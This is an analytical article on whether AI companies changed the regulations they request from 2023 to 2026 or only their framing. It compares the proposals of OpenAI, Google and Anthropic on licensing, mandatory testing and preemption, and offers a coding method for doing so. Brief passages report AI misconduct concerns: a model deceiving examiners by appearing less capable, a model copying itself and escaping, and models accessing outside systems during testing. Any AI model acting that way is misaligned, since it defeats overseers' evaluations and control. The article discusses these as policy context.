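# Have AI companies changed the rules they ask for, or only the words they use?

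## What would count as a change in an AI company's policy position?

AI companies have taken part in the debate over AI regulation since soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI, Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Microsoft and others send executives to testify before Congress, respond to federal agencies' requests for comment, publish their own proposals, and support or oppose state bills. Most of these proposals concern frontier developers, the companies building the most capable general-purpose models. Laws usually define these developers by the computing power used to train a model and by the company's revenue.

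In these settings, the companies' executives spoke of safety and catastrophe in 2023 and mostly of China and competitiveness in 2025, then began talking about danger again in 2026. This change in vocabulary doesn't show whether the companies want different laws than they used to.

### Frame and ask

A frame is the reason a company gives for a proposal and the vocabulary that goes with it, such as safety or national security. An ask is a specific request to lawmakers or officials, precise enough that an observer could later tell whether they had granted it. "Congress should take AI risk seriously" is a frame without an ask. Adding "Congress should require a government test before release" would supply one, though it lacks detail about which models need the test and what happens to a model that fails. Each of those details would be a provision, which is one operative element of an ask or a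 bill, such as who is covered, what they must do or who may stop them.

Words and asks can each change or stay the same, which gives four combinations. The company in these examples is invented.

| Words | Asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | Stay | It cites catastrophic risk in both years, and in both years wants a law requiring outside tests. |
| Change | Stay | It wants a federal testing lab "to prevent disaster", then the same lab with the same powers "to beat China". |
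| Stay | Change | It cites catastrophic risk in both years, but first wants government permission before release and later only a published report. |
| Change | Change | It wants government permission before release for safety's sake, then an end to state testing laws for the sake of competitiveness. |

Reporters quickly notice when a company changes its wording, but they can miss a change in the rules it asks for. Suppose a company used to ask for a rule requiring developers to get permission, and now asks only that they publish a report. If it still talks about catastrophe, it will look consistent to anyone who follows only its speeches. A company's own safety commitments, such as a promise to halt a project that becomes dangerous, are separate from the laws it asks for.

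### How the vocabulary moved

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee at a hearing titled "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Senator Richard Blumenthal opened it as the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI". On May 8, 2025, Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation". The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, said in announcing it that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th*, 2025). Sharon Goldman wrote that Altman's 2023 comments mentioned AI safety dozens of times, while such references were notably absent in 2025 (*Sam Altman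 urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*, 2025).

That is a real difference, but committees choose the titles of hearings, and witnesses answer the questions senators ask. Goldman herself acknowledged that the 2025 session was all about geopolitical stakes. Altman had also raised the later theme in 2023, when he told the subcommittee that building powerful AI with democratic values in mind "means that US leadership is critical" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

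OpenAI's written submission of March 13, 2025 has the same problem as evidence, because it answered a government request in the request's own language. NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, was collecting ideas for the government's AI Action Plan. Its *Request for Information* (2025) asked what would sustain America's "AI dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. Lehane (2025), replying as OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, began the document with a sentence from President Trump's Executive Order 14179 that declares a national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance" and ends with economic competitiveness and national security. Lehane then described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and called OpenAI's own proposals "freedom-focused".

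Speakers can use their own words more freely in an interview. Talking to Axios that March, Lehane described a "vibe shift" in how people saw the technology and suggested that "maybe the biggest risk here is actually missing out on the opportunity". He was also open about the audience, saying that OpenAI's work was "intersecting with where the administration is going".

By June 2026, AI companies' policy papers were discussing severe dangers again. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, lists severe risks the law should reduce, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of human control, and progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. The same month, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which covers "catastrophic risks" from biological weapons, offensive cyber operations,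 loss of control and automated research. The federal government's position had also shifted. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, noted that OpenAI's blueprint came out the day after a White House executive order on AI innovation and security, in a week when Altman was meeting congressional leaders.

The race with China was still part of the companies' vocabulary in 2026. In its blueprint, OpenAI also asks for tighter export controls on chips, and describes leadership in computing power as an economic priority, a national security priority and "a frontier safety strategy". When a company justifies the same goal on all three grounds, sorting documents into safety ones and competitiveness ones isn't very informative.

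### The legal terms

Licensing requires a developer or a model to have government permission before development or release. Mandatory evaluation requires someone to test the model, whether or not anyone has the power to stop its release. Blocking authority is the legal power of an agency or court to prevent, restrict or reverse a model's release.

OpenAI and Anthropic can both truthfully say they favor mandatory testing, but their June 2026 proposals differ in what would happen if a model did badly. OpenAI would have the law require a federal evaluation of the most capable models before public release, but the evaluator could only recommend fixes, and the developer would still decide whether to deploy. Anthropic would also require outside evaluation, and it sets out ways an agency could go further, with fines, bans on deploying further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already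 in use. Some senators also wanted the government to have stronger powers. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that combined the authority to block models with a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others.

OpenAI's evaluator would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. In June 2026 it still lacked a firm basis in law. A House draft bill that month would have formally established it and given it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

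Liability is legal responsibility to pay for harm caused. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that an Illinois bill, SB 3444, would remove frontier developers' liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or destroyed property worth more than $1 billion. OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

A safe harbour protects those who meet stated conditions from liability or penalties, so its effect depends mostly on what the conditions are. OpenAI's March 2025 submission proposed this protection for companies that joined a voluntary partnership with the government. Anthropic's 2026 framework rejects safe harbours, so a company would not gain immunity from state law by complying with every federal rule.

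Preemption means that federal law overrides state laws. It takes an act of Congress, as Lehane acknowledged in a footnote to the 2025 submission. It can be broad or narrow, permanent or temporary. The House draft would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Anthropic would allow preemption only alongside a rigorous federal regime, and only for the particular functions Congress had chosen to take over. So "supports preemption" is a vague description of a company's position unless it specifies which state laws would be overridden and what would replace them.

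### Where companies state their positions

A request for comment, or request for information, is an agency's public call for views. The agency chooses the topic and often sets the tone, and a company that wants its views considered has good reason to match both.

The Judiciary Committee swears in witnesses before they testify, and senators can press them on the spot and send written questions afterwards, as four senators did to Altman in 2023. Testimony is therefore useful for finding out what a company will say under pressure, but less useful for exact terms. In 2025, for example, Altman said he would "deviate from script" and used his opening statement to tell a story about his childhood in St. Louis, leaving the policy basics to his written testimony.

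A company writing a blueprint or framework chooses the subject, has time to get the wording right, and can leave hard choices open. OpenAI described its recommendations on institutions as guiding principles and left many details for later. Anthropic presented the enforcement powers it proposed as a range of options for policymakers to combine, and suggested they could begin with a lighter version. That is candid, but it makes the request less definite. If Congress enacted only the lightest option, Anthropic could fairly say either that it had got what it proposed or that it had not.

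Bill text leaves little room for vagueness, since a statute needs definitions, thresholds and penalties. But not all bill text has the same standing. The House's Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 was a discussion draft, which LawAI, a legal research group, describes as a text that sponsors are circulating for reactions and have not yet introduced. Companies write bill text too. In October 2026, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported on the reaction to a bill that Anthropic had drafted. A company that endorses a legislator's bill accepts somebody else's wording, including the parts it would have left out of its own blueprint.

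### Rival readings of the record

Many observers think the companies reversed themselves. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the May 2025 hearing a "notable shift in posture" for Altman and some other industry leaders. Altman had raised the idea of licensing in 2023, but at the hearing he said that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". Taken at face value, those two statements show a change in what he asked for. OpenAI has also acknowledged moving in the other direction. In September 2026, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He added that the company had not endorsed some of the bills in the past and had reconsidered after a "recent jump in capabilities".

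Such a reversal may still require little new work from a company. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) argued that well-resourced frontier labs already did everything on OpenAI's list, while smaller rivals would have to build a department to comply. OpenAI says the requirements should apply only to a handful of well-resourced labs. If a bill really limited them that way, it would address much of the complaint about the burden on smaller rivals.

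A second camp thinks the companies are making the same requests in whatever language their current audience prefers. The call for one national standard is an example. In March 2025, Lehane warned that a "patchwork" of state rules would undermine American leadership in AI. In July 2026, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, warned of a patchwork again but argued that a national standard was the best policy "if safety is the priority". OpenAI also argued from competitiveness that year, in *Keeping America out in front on AI*, which makes the case for federal evaluation and national standards largely on the ground that differing state rules slow American innovators down.

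The translation reading fits that one provision well but fits the whole package badly. A company can keep asking Congress to override the states while changing what it offers in return. The federal scheme OpenAI wanted in place of state law was voluntary in 2025, but in 2026 it included required evaluations, audits and incident reports.

At least one early request was specific enough for a company to reverse. Goldman recalls that at the 2023 hearing Altman proposed a new federal agency to license and audit AI models, and a company can certainly drop such a proposal. The request in his opening statement may have been too vague to reverse. He said only that the government "might consider" licensing and testing for models above "a threshold of capabilities". He named no threshold, and nobody could check whether Congress had granted a request to consider something.

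The last reading challenges the distinction between frame and ask. If the words shape the rules, a new frame matters even if every ask stays the same. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (August 2025) takes this view, arguing that companies' requests for regulatory relief in return for voluntary cooperation show how directly they tie geopolitical rivalry to domestic policy. Companies were making this link before ChatGPT. The paper cites talking points that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, prepared for Senate testimony in 2018, which included a warning that breaking up his company would strengthen Chinese ones.

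Lehane's 2025 submission, which asked for lighter rules, shows how the mechanism might work. He argued that state AI laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. A legislator who accepts that has a reason to resist almost any domestic duty, including duties that no company has asked to avoid. But OpenAI's own writing from 2026 counts against the strong version of this reading, because it uses the language of the race to argue for heavier rules, in the form of federal evaluation of frontier models.

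## How can two proposals be compared without relying on their vocabulary?

A reader can compare a company's policy paper with an older one from the same company by crossing out the frame in each and comparing what remains. For example, in the invented sentence "To keep America ahead of China, Congress should require developers of frontier models to give CAISI thirty days to test each one before release," the words before the first comma are the frame, and the rest is what the company is asking for.

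Most policy papers contain several requests, so the reader has to separate them before comparing papers. In 2023 OpenAI sent a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that was studying how to hold AI companies accountable. NTIA's March 2024 report on the responses cited OpenAI once for considering required risk assessments before deployment, and once for favoring voluntary commitments on matters such as pre-deployment testing. Labeling the whole comment either compulsory or voluntary would leave out one of these positions.

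For each ask, the reader fills in ten fields.

| Field | Answers that would count as different |
|---|---|
| Who is covered | All AI developers, or only those above a computing threshold |
| What they must do | Publish a report, or submit to an outside test |
| Whether it is compulsory | A legal duty, or an invitation |
| When it applies | Before training, before release, or after an accident |
| Who judges compliance | The company, a hired auditor, an agency or a court |
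| What that judge may do | Advise, order repairs, or block a release |
| The penalty | None, a fine, or a ban on further releases |
| The effect on liability | Injured people can sue more easily, less easily, or as before |
| The effect on state law | States keep their rules, or lose some or all of them |
| What the company wants in return | Nothing, legal protection, or access to a market |

"Who judges" and "what that judge may do" need separate rows because a company can name a respected agency as overseer but give it no power to act. The last row records any conditions the company attaches to its offer. If a company will accept mandatory tests only when Congress overrides state law, a reader who records the tests without that condition will think the offer more generous than it is. If a document doesn't address a field, the entry should be "not stated" rather than "no".

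### Two tests

In the substitution test, the reader rewrites an ask in the other vocabulary and checks whether any field changes. For example, the invented sentence about China can be rewritten as "To keep dangerous models away from the public, Congress should require developers of frontier models to give CAISI thirty days to test each one before release." All ten entries stay the same, so a company that moved from one version to the other would have changed only its frame.

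The test also protects against crossing out too much. For example, a proposal might ask CAISI to test models "for risks to national security". Changing "national security" to "public safety" would expand CAISI's job, which might then include checking whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice. In that sentence, "national security" defines which risks CAISI tests for, so it belongs in the second row of the table and has to stay.

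In the case test, the reader looks for a model release that one version of an ask would forbid or penalize and the other would not. Suppose a developer releases a powerful model without letting any outsider examine it first. That would violate a mandatory evaluation law, but a voluntary testing scheme would allow it. If nobody can find such a release, the two versions may differ only in wording. But the case test misses some real differences. Two proposals could permit the same releases and still differ on who pays when a release causes harm, so the comparison starts with the fields.

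### Google on who should regulate AI

Google is a good test case because it addressed the choice of regulator in two replies to federal requests for comment, twenty-one months apart. The first, which Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'* (2023) quotes at length, went to NTIA in June 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft executives had recently suggested licensing, and Google disagreed. Rather than a "Department of AI", it wanted a "hub-and-spoke approach", in which a central agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, would inform the regulators that already oversee particular industries. Google argued that regulators with experience in finance or health care would handle AI in those fields better than a new agency writing "upstream rules" for every use at once.

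The second reply, Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), went to the Trump administration on March 13, 2025. Google now welcomed the goal of sustaining American AI dominance and complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". The table below leaves out those reasons and compares the two positions. The 2023 column relies on Reason's quotations, NTIA's report and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability*, and "none reported" means none of the three mentions such a request.

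| Field | June 2023 | March 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies using AI in regulated sectors, especially for high-risk purposes | Specific AI applications, in proportion to risk; also the most capable models, for testing | Same core, with testing added |
| What they must do | Follow existing rules, as regulators clarify them for AI | Follow existing sector rules, with direct intervention only where "demonstrably necessary" | Same |
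| Compulsory? | Where existing law binds them | Where existing law binds them; the added tests are voluntary | Same |
| When | When AI goes into use in a sector | When AI goes into use; generally no checkpoints on model development | Same |
| Who judges | Sector regulators, with guidance from NIST or a similar agency | Sector regulators, by implication; NIST and the Commerce Department lead on voluntary tests | Same core |
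| What the judge may do | Use existing powers | Use existing powers | Same |
| Penalty | None reported | Not stated | Nothing to compare |
| Liability | None reported | Each party answers for the steps it controls; developers do not answer for customers' misuse | Cannot tell |
| State law | None reported | Federal law overrides state laws on frontier models | Cannot tell |
| In return | None reported | Models tested with the home government should need no further government tests abroad | Cannot tell |

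Google's position on which body should regulate AI barely changed. In both 2023 and 2025, it wanted existing regulators in charge, with technical help from NIST. According to the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?*, the problem with letting NIST set the rules is that it lacks the authority to enforce them. Google's 2025 proposal left this weakness in place, giving NIST only voluntary evaluations to run. It is harder to tell whether the rest of the 2025 package reflects a change in what Google wanted. Google may have newly decided that it wanted limits on developers' liability, or it may have wanted them in 2023 and seen no reason to tell NTIA.

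The substitution test gives the same result as the table. No field changes when Google's 2023 reason is put in front of its 2025 request: "Because medical regulators understand medical AI best, regulation should build on existing sector rules." The case test gives a less clear result. If a hospital installs a diagnostic chatbot that breaks medical safety rules, both versions leave the matter to the medical regulator. If a developer releases a frontier model that nobody outside the company has tested, no federal agency would object under either version. The versions differ only if a state has banned untested releases, because the 2025 version would override the ban. Even that difference depends on the assumption that Google was content with state rules in 2023.

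The pair is also limited because Google's framing changed less than Altman's. In the passages Reason quotes from 2023, Google was already talking about curing diseases and creating prosperity, not about catastrophe.

Google's position on the regulator later changed. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. This would be a private, industry-funded body with a board of independent directors and company representatives, and a federal agency would supervise it. It is modeled partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. A model might count as frontier if its training took 10^26 arithmetic operations, until experts could write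 a definition based on what models can do.

Each member would publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit of its compliance with that framework. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, a member would have to attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework and applied suitable testing standards.

Under the case test, a developer that released a new frontier model without ever publishing a safety framework would have broken no rule that Google wanted in March 2025, but would have broken one it proposed in June 2026. The consequences are less clear. Google says the bodies it modeled the FARO on "write and enforce binding rules", but it names no consequence for a lab that fails verification and doesn't say whether a FARO could stop a release.

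In 2023 Google objected to a new agency writing upstream rules, but the FARO it later asked for would write upstream rules for frontier developers. A FARO does differ from a Department of AI, since it would be private and would deal only with frontier models, and Google still wants existing law to govern everyday AI products. These differences are better evidence that Google has been consistent about the institution than about the rules. Its wording hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. Google was still writing about American leadership and a "global race" when it asked for the new regulator.

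### Traps

A company's silence about an idea doesn't mean it has warmed to it. Google raised no objection to a Department of AI in March 2025, but the White House had asked how to avoid burdensome requirements. A company answering that question had little reason to argue against an agency the administration was unlikely to create.

Other statements, like Altman's suggestion that the government "might consider" licensing, are too vague to reverse. Newsio (2023) carried a report that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, had told the Post he was "not opposed" to a new regulator that would license large language models. He added that NIST was already well placed to lead. If Google had opposed licensing the next day, it would have contradicted Walker's tone but not any request he had made. Both men's remarks should be recorded as "no ask".

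The baseline, meaning the law in force or in prospect when a company makes its request, also changes. In 2026 Google wanted frontier labs to give the government early access to models that push ahead in sensitive areas of national security. As Google pointed out, a White House executive order had just outlined the same early access, so the company was partly asking for something the government had already begun. Its position had therefore toughened less than a comparison with the voluntary evaluations of 2025 would suggest. A company that asks for voluntary testing when no law exists is offering a little more oversight, but if it makes the same request after Congress has made testing mandatory, it is asking for a repeal.

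A comparison of two proposals should record any conditions attached to their requests. Google's 2025 passage on liability begins "To the extent a government imposes specific legal obligations" on high-risk systems, then explains how to divide them among developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users. The passage requests neither that governments impose obligations nor that they impose none, but a reader who drops the opening clause could quote it as evidence for either.

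Differences between audiences can look like differences over time. NTIA (2023) asked how companies could provide assurance that their systems were "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy". The 2025 request was about sustaining American dominance. Google wrote about power lines and export controls in 2025, but their absence from its 2023 comment would not be evidence that its views had changed, since NTIA had asked about accountability. Choosing two documents of the same type, as in the Google pair, reduces this problem, but only comparing answers to the same question eliminates it.

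Finally, a public ask may be what economists call cheap talk, a statement that carries no penalty or commitment for the speaker. A company can gain goodwill by calling for a strict law that it expects Congress never to pass. Neither the fields nor the two tests can detect this, because they cover only the text of the proposal. Actions that carry a risk for the company are better evidence. For example, a company that endorses a strict bill shortly before a vote may end up having to obey it.

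### Checking the coding with a second reader

Filling in the fields takes judgment, so two people should do it separately and then compare their answers. Suppose they look at two pairs of proposals, which gives them twenty fields, and mark each field "same" or "changed". They agree on 17 of the 20, or 85 percent. That sounds impressive, but two people flipping coins would agree on about half. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

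$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of fields on which the readers agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. Say the first reader marked 10 of the 20 fields "changed" and the second marked 11. If they had assigned those marks at random, we would expect both to choose "changed" on 0.5 × 0.55 of the fields and "same" on 0.5 × 0.45, which gives a total $p_e$ of 0.5. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.70, meaning the readers achieved 70 percent of the possible agreement beyond chance.

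With only twenty fields, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the kappa of 0.70 is about 0.4 to 1. Kappa also measures only agreement, so two readers who both mistake silence for opposition will still score highly. The three fields on which the readers disagreed probably deserve more attention than the kappa score, since a disagreement often means that the company worded its request loosely or the readers defined the field badly.

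### What counting themes can reveal

In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School study, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) analyzed all 10,068 comments the government published from its 2025 request for input on the AI Action Plan. They read 45 closely, including 16 from large technology companies. They also used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort the full set by type of organization and assign each comment up to two of six "worldviews": accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk.

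After 485 comments were discarded as off-topic, unserious or too vague, 16 remained from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from civil society. Civil society was defined very broadly to include private individuals, governments, trade associations and companies outside technology, such as PepsiCo.

The researchers found that industry broadly wanted American leadership and light regulation but disagreed about much else. They placed OpenAI, Meta and Amazon among the accelerationists, while Microsoft and IBM put more weight on trust and documentation. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation. Industry said little about safety, with Anthropic a notable exception. Civil society groups cared more about fairness, accountability and ways for injured people to seek redress, and tended to welcome state laws that the companies wanted Congress to override.

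To check the sorting, Carvão and colleagues compared Gemini's labels with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed about 99 percent of the time on the type of organization and about 85 percent on worldview. The researchers didn't report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, but we can estimate it for the first figure. About 97 percent of the comments they kept came from civil society, so two models assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree roughly 95 percent of the time. If the comments used for the check had the same mix, kappa would be about 0.81, which is still good but less striking than 99 percent. The worldview figure is harder to interpret because each comment could have two labels, and the researchers don't explain whether matching on one counted as agreement. They also refined the model's instructions after the comparison.

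The worldview labels depend partly on vocabulary, which is a larger problem for anyone who wants to know what companies asked for. The instructions told the model to look past key phrases and infer each writer's priorities. But they also listed "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase, and told the model to classify any comment that emphasized American leadership in international competition as the work of a national security hawk. That rule fails the substitution test, because a company could justify a request for mandatory testing by the race with China instead of by fairness and receive a different label with all ten fields unchanged.

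The labels fit Google's submission loosely. In their discussion, Carvão and colleagues count Google among the responsible AI advocates because it wants regulation in proportion to risk, but elsewhere they call it an accelerationist because it opposes a patchwork of state laws. The submission supports both descriptions, but neither specifies which agency Google wanted in charge. Summaries can also omit conditions. The researchers describe Anthropic as advocating mandatory evaluations of models for abilities that bear on national security, but the sentence they quote from Anthropic would require tests only "if there is evidence" that AI systems pose critical national security risks.

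Sorting by theme shows what each group chose to talk about and what it left out. Carvão and colleagues found that industry respondents rarely mentioned algorithmic discrimination, which no comparison of individual asks would have revealed. Sorting by theme is also a quick way to find the passages worth coding. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, arranged excerpts from the 2025 submissions by topic. Under security and safety, it reported that Anthropic and Google had both stressed the national security implications of frontier models. The "compulsory" field shows a difference that this shared theme hides, because Google wanted voluntary evaluations and Anthropic wanted required ones if there was evidence of risk.

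The Harvard study also covers only one moment, so it can't show whether anyone changed position. The material for a better comparison is public. Of the 16 large technology companies in the study, at least seven had also answered NTIA in 2023: Adobe, Anthropic, Google, Intel, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Two readers could each compare the earlier and later submissions from all seven companies on the ten fields, then check their seventy judgments against each other.

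## Did support for licensing and mandatory testing disappear, or change form?

Altman's opening statement to the Senate in May 2023 was too vague to count as a request, but he became more specific later in the hearing. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". In Hendrix's transcript, Altman answers that he would create an agency that licenses "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the license away. He would set "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed" and require audits by experts who work for neither the company nor the agency.

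An observer could tell whether Congress had granted that request. By 2025 OpenAI was asking for voluntary testing instead, and in 2026 it asked for mandatory testing by an agency that could not stop a release. The table compares five OpenAI texts from those years.

| Text | Covered models | Compulsory? | When | Who judges | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, May 2023 | Those above a capability or computing threshold | Yes | Before development and release | A new agency, plus independent auditors | Yes. A model must pass, and the agency can revoke a license |
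| Submission to the White House, March 2025 | Those of any company that volunteers | No | Not stated | A Commerce Department body | None |
| Altman's testimony, May 2025 | Not stated | Not stated for testing | Not stated | Not stated for testing; industry works out standards first | Opposed |
| Blueprint, June 2026 | "The most capable frontier models" | Yes, once CAISI has the capacity | Before public release, within a deadline | CAISI, plus outside assessors and auditors | Ruled out |
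| Call for national rules, September 2026 | Those of a "handful" of well-resourced labs | Yes | As in the blueprint | As in the blueprint | Not stated, though OpenAI wants shared standards for slowing or stopping |

An invented case shows what these differences mean. Testers find that a new frontier model can reliably help someone with little scientific training make a dangerous virus, and the developer wants to release it anyway.

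### The 2023 license

Under the scheme Altman described to Kennedy, the developer would have to fix the model or keep it off the market. His example of a dangerous ability was a model copying itself and escaping onto other computers. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which abilities should bring a model under the licensing rules, Altman suggested that one threshold could be whether the model "could help create novel biological agents".

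Senator Lindsey Graham wanted an agency that could shut down a developer by revoking its license if it ignored the rules. Altman replied, "Clearly that should be part of what an agency can do".

Altman wanted to license only systems closer to artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the license was "not for what these models are capable of today." Startups, researchers and open-source projects would face lighter rules. He told Ossoff that a computing threshold would be the easiest way to decide which systems needed a license, though he preferred a threshold based on what a model can do. Pressed for examples, he also suggested the ability to persuade or manipulate people. That would cover many more models than a biological threshold, arguably including some that existed in 2023. Altman had asked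 to send a considered answer later, so these examples are weak evidence of where he wanted to set the threshold.

His prepared text was milder than his answers. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, called it "vital" that companies building the most powerful models put them through internal and external testing before release and publish the results. To ensure this, he wrote, the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold of capabilities. A developer can register a model just by telling the government about it, whereas the government can refuse a license. If Congress had chosen registration, the developer of the virus model would have had to test it and publish the alarming result, but could then have released it.

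Christina Montgomery of IBM, who also testified, did not want licensing. She preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, and when Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said she didn't think so. Commentators complained that Altman had left out most of the design of his licensing proposal. *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, published that week in the newsletter Understanding AI, called the proposal "a dramatic expansion of federal power" and found little sign that anyone had worked out how it would operate. Margot Kaminski, a legal scholar at the University of Colorado, told the newsletter that she was "a little perplexed" by it.

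Understanding AI also raised two objections that any licensing scheme would have to answer. The rules could entrench companies such as Google and OpenAI by making it harder for startups to build competing models. And a model dangerous enough to need a license might deceive the examiners by appearing less capable than it is.

### Voluntary tests and a "disastrous" idea

By March 2025 OpenAI was no longer asking for a license or a compulsory test. In its submission to the White House, Lehane proposed that a Commerce Department body, perhaps a remade AI Safety Institute, should work with companies on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The body would let companies test models on secure federal premises, coordinate standards for evaluating the national security risks of frontier models, and share classified intelligence about threats with them. To attract companies, the government would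 protect the information they shared, give them relief from state laws, and make it easier for them to win federal contracts.

The developer of the virus model could decline to take part. If it took part, federal experts might learn of the danger before the public did and help the company reduce it, but Lehane gave them no way to delay the release.

Lehane didn't mention licensing, which proves little by itself, but he described testing as "purely voluntary and optional," making clear that it would not be compulsory.

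At the Senate Commerce Committee hearing on May 8, 2025, chairman Ted Cruz criticized European rules and a California bill that he said would have created a "DMV for AI model registration". He then asked the witnesses how harmful it would be "to winning the race for ai" if America followed the EU and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous."

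According to Lima-Strong's summary of the hearing, Altman applied that word to proposals that would make developers vet their systems before release. That description is broader than Cruz's question, which was about government permission, not testing. Altman then talked about access to training data, computing infrastructure and chip manufacturing, and said he was nervous about the government setting standards too early.

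Elsewhere in the hearing, Senator John Hickenlooper asked Altman whether independent evaluations, "done voluntarily", could help check a company's own results. Altman said that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process and had found problems its own staff might have missed. Because Hickenlooper had specified voluntary tests, the exchange doesn't show whether Altman would have accepted compulsory ones, and no senator asked him.

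Cruz's question was also loaded. Hardly any witness would defend a process that the questioner had already called heavy-handed, and Senator Brian Schatz said soon afterwards that he didn't think anyone on the committee was proposing European-style preapproval. But Altman could have replied that broad approval rules would be a mistake and that a license for a few extremely powerful models might still make sense. He had drawn that distinction for Hirono two years earlier, but he didn't repeat it for Cruz.

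Altman's exchange with Schatz suggests that he really had changed his mind. Asked whether self-regulation was enough, he said no, and that some policy was good, but that experience had made him "more afraid that it could go too far". As an example, he told Senator Eric Schmitt that OpenAI often launched new products later in the European Union because models had to go through a long process there before release. He thought a country that was always months behind would find it hard to compete.

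### Compulsory tests without a veto

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint again called for mandatory testing. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the law would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine what a model could do, how well its safeguards worked, and how much risk remained in the system as the public would use it. OpenAI said CAISI's job would be to evaluate models and recommend fixes, "not to approve or block deployments".

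In the virus case, CAISI would presumably find the problem and urge the developer to fix it. The developer could still release the model, but it would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. The blueprint would also require companies to "implement appropriate safeguards" against severe risks and explain why any remaining risk was under control. They would face "enforceable consequences" for failing to meet their safety obligations, so a developer that released the virus model with no protections might face a penalty afterwards. OpenAI doesn't say how large the penalty would be or who would decide whether safeguards were appropriate.

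The law would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release its model "without penalty". The public might then get the virus model without any government findings about it.

In the blueprint, OpenAI wants federal agencies to ban frontier systems from government devices unless the systems have undergone a recognized safety evaluation. That would give developers who want government customers another reason to cooperate. But OpenAI doesn't say that a bad result would lead to a ban.

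OpenAI also continued to recommend the outside audits that Altman had called for in 2023, and described them in more detail. Every year, large frontier developers would hire an independent auditor to check that they were following the safety rules, including their own published frameworks. Separately, organizations certified by CAISI would carry out periodic technical assessments covering progress toward recursive self-improvement and the powerful models that companies use internally, which a test before public release could miss.

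In July, Lehane argued that CAISI could help shift policy "toward preventing harm before it occurs, rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". Someone could argue for a license in the same terms. But without blocking authority, CAISI could prevent harm only when a developer took its advice or feared the publicity.

The government was already testing some models by then. Lehane wrote that labs were going through federal evaluations for cyber risks before officials had finished the framework for those evaluations. That makes the 2026 request a smaller step than the same request would have been in 2023, when there was no such program. Making the tests mandatory would mostly affect labs that wanted to opt out.

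On September 9, Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. Reuters connected the timing to a series of accidents. Shah reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that models from several developers, including OpenAI, had accessed outside systems during testing. Lehane referred readers to the June blueprint for the details of testing, but went further than the blueprint by asking governments to establish "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop".

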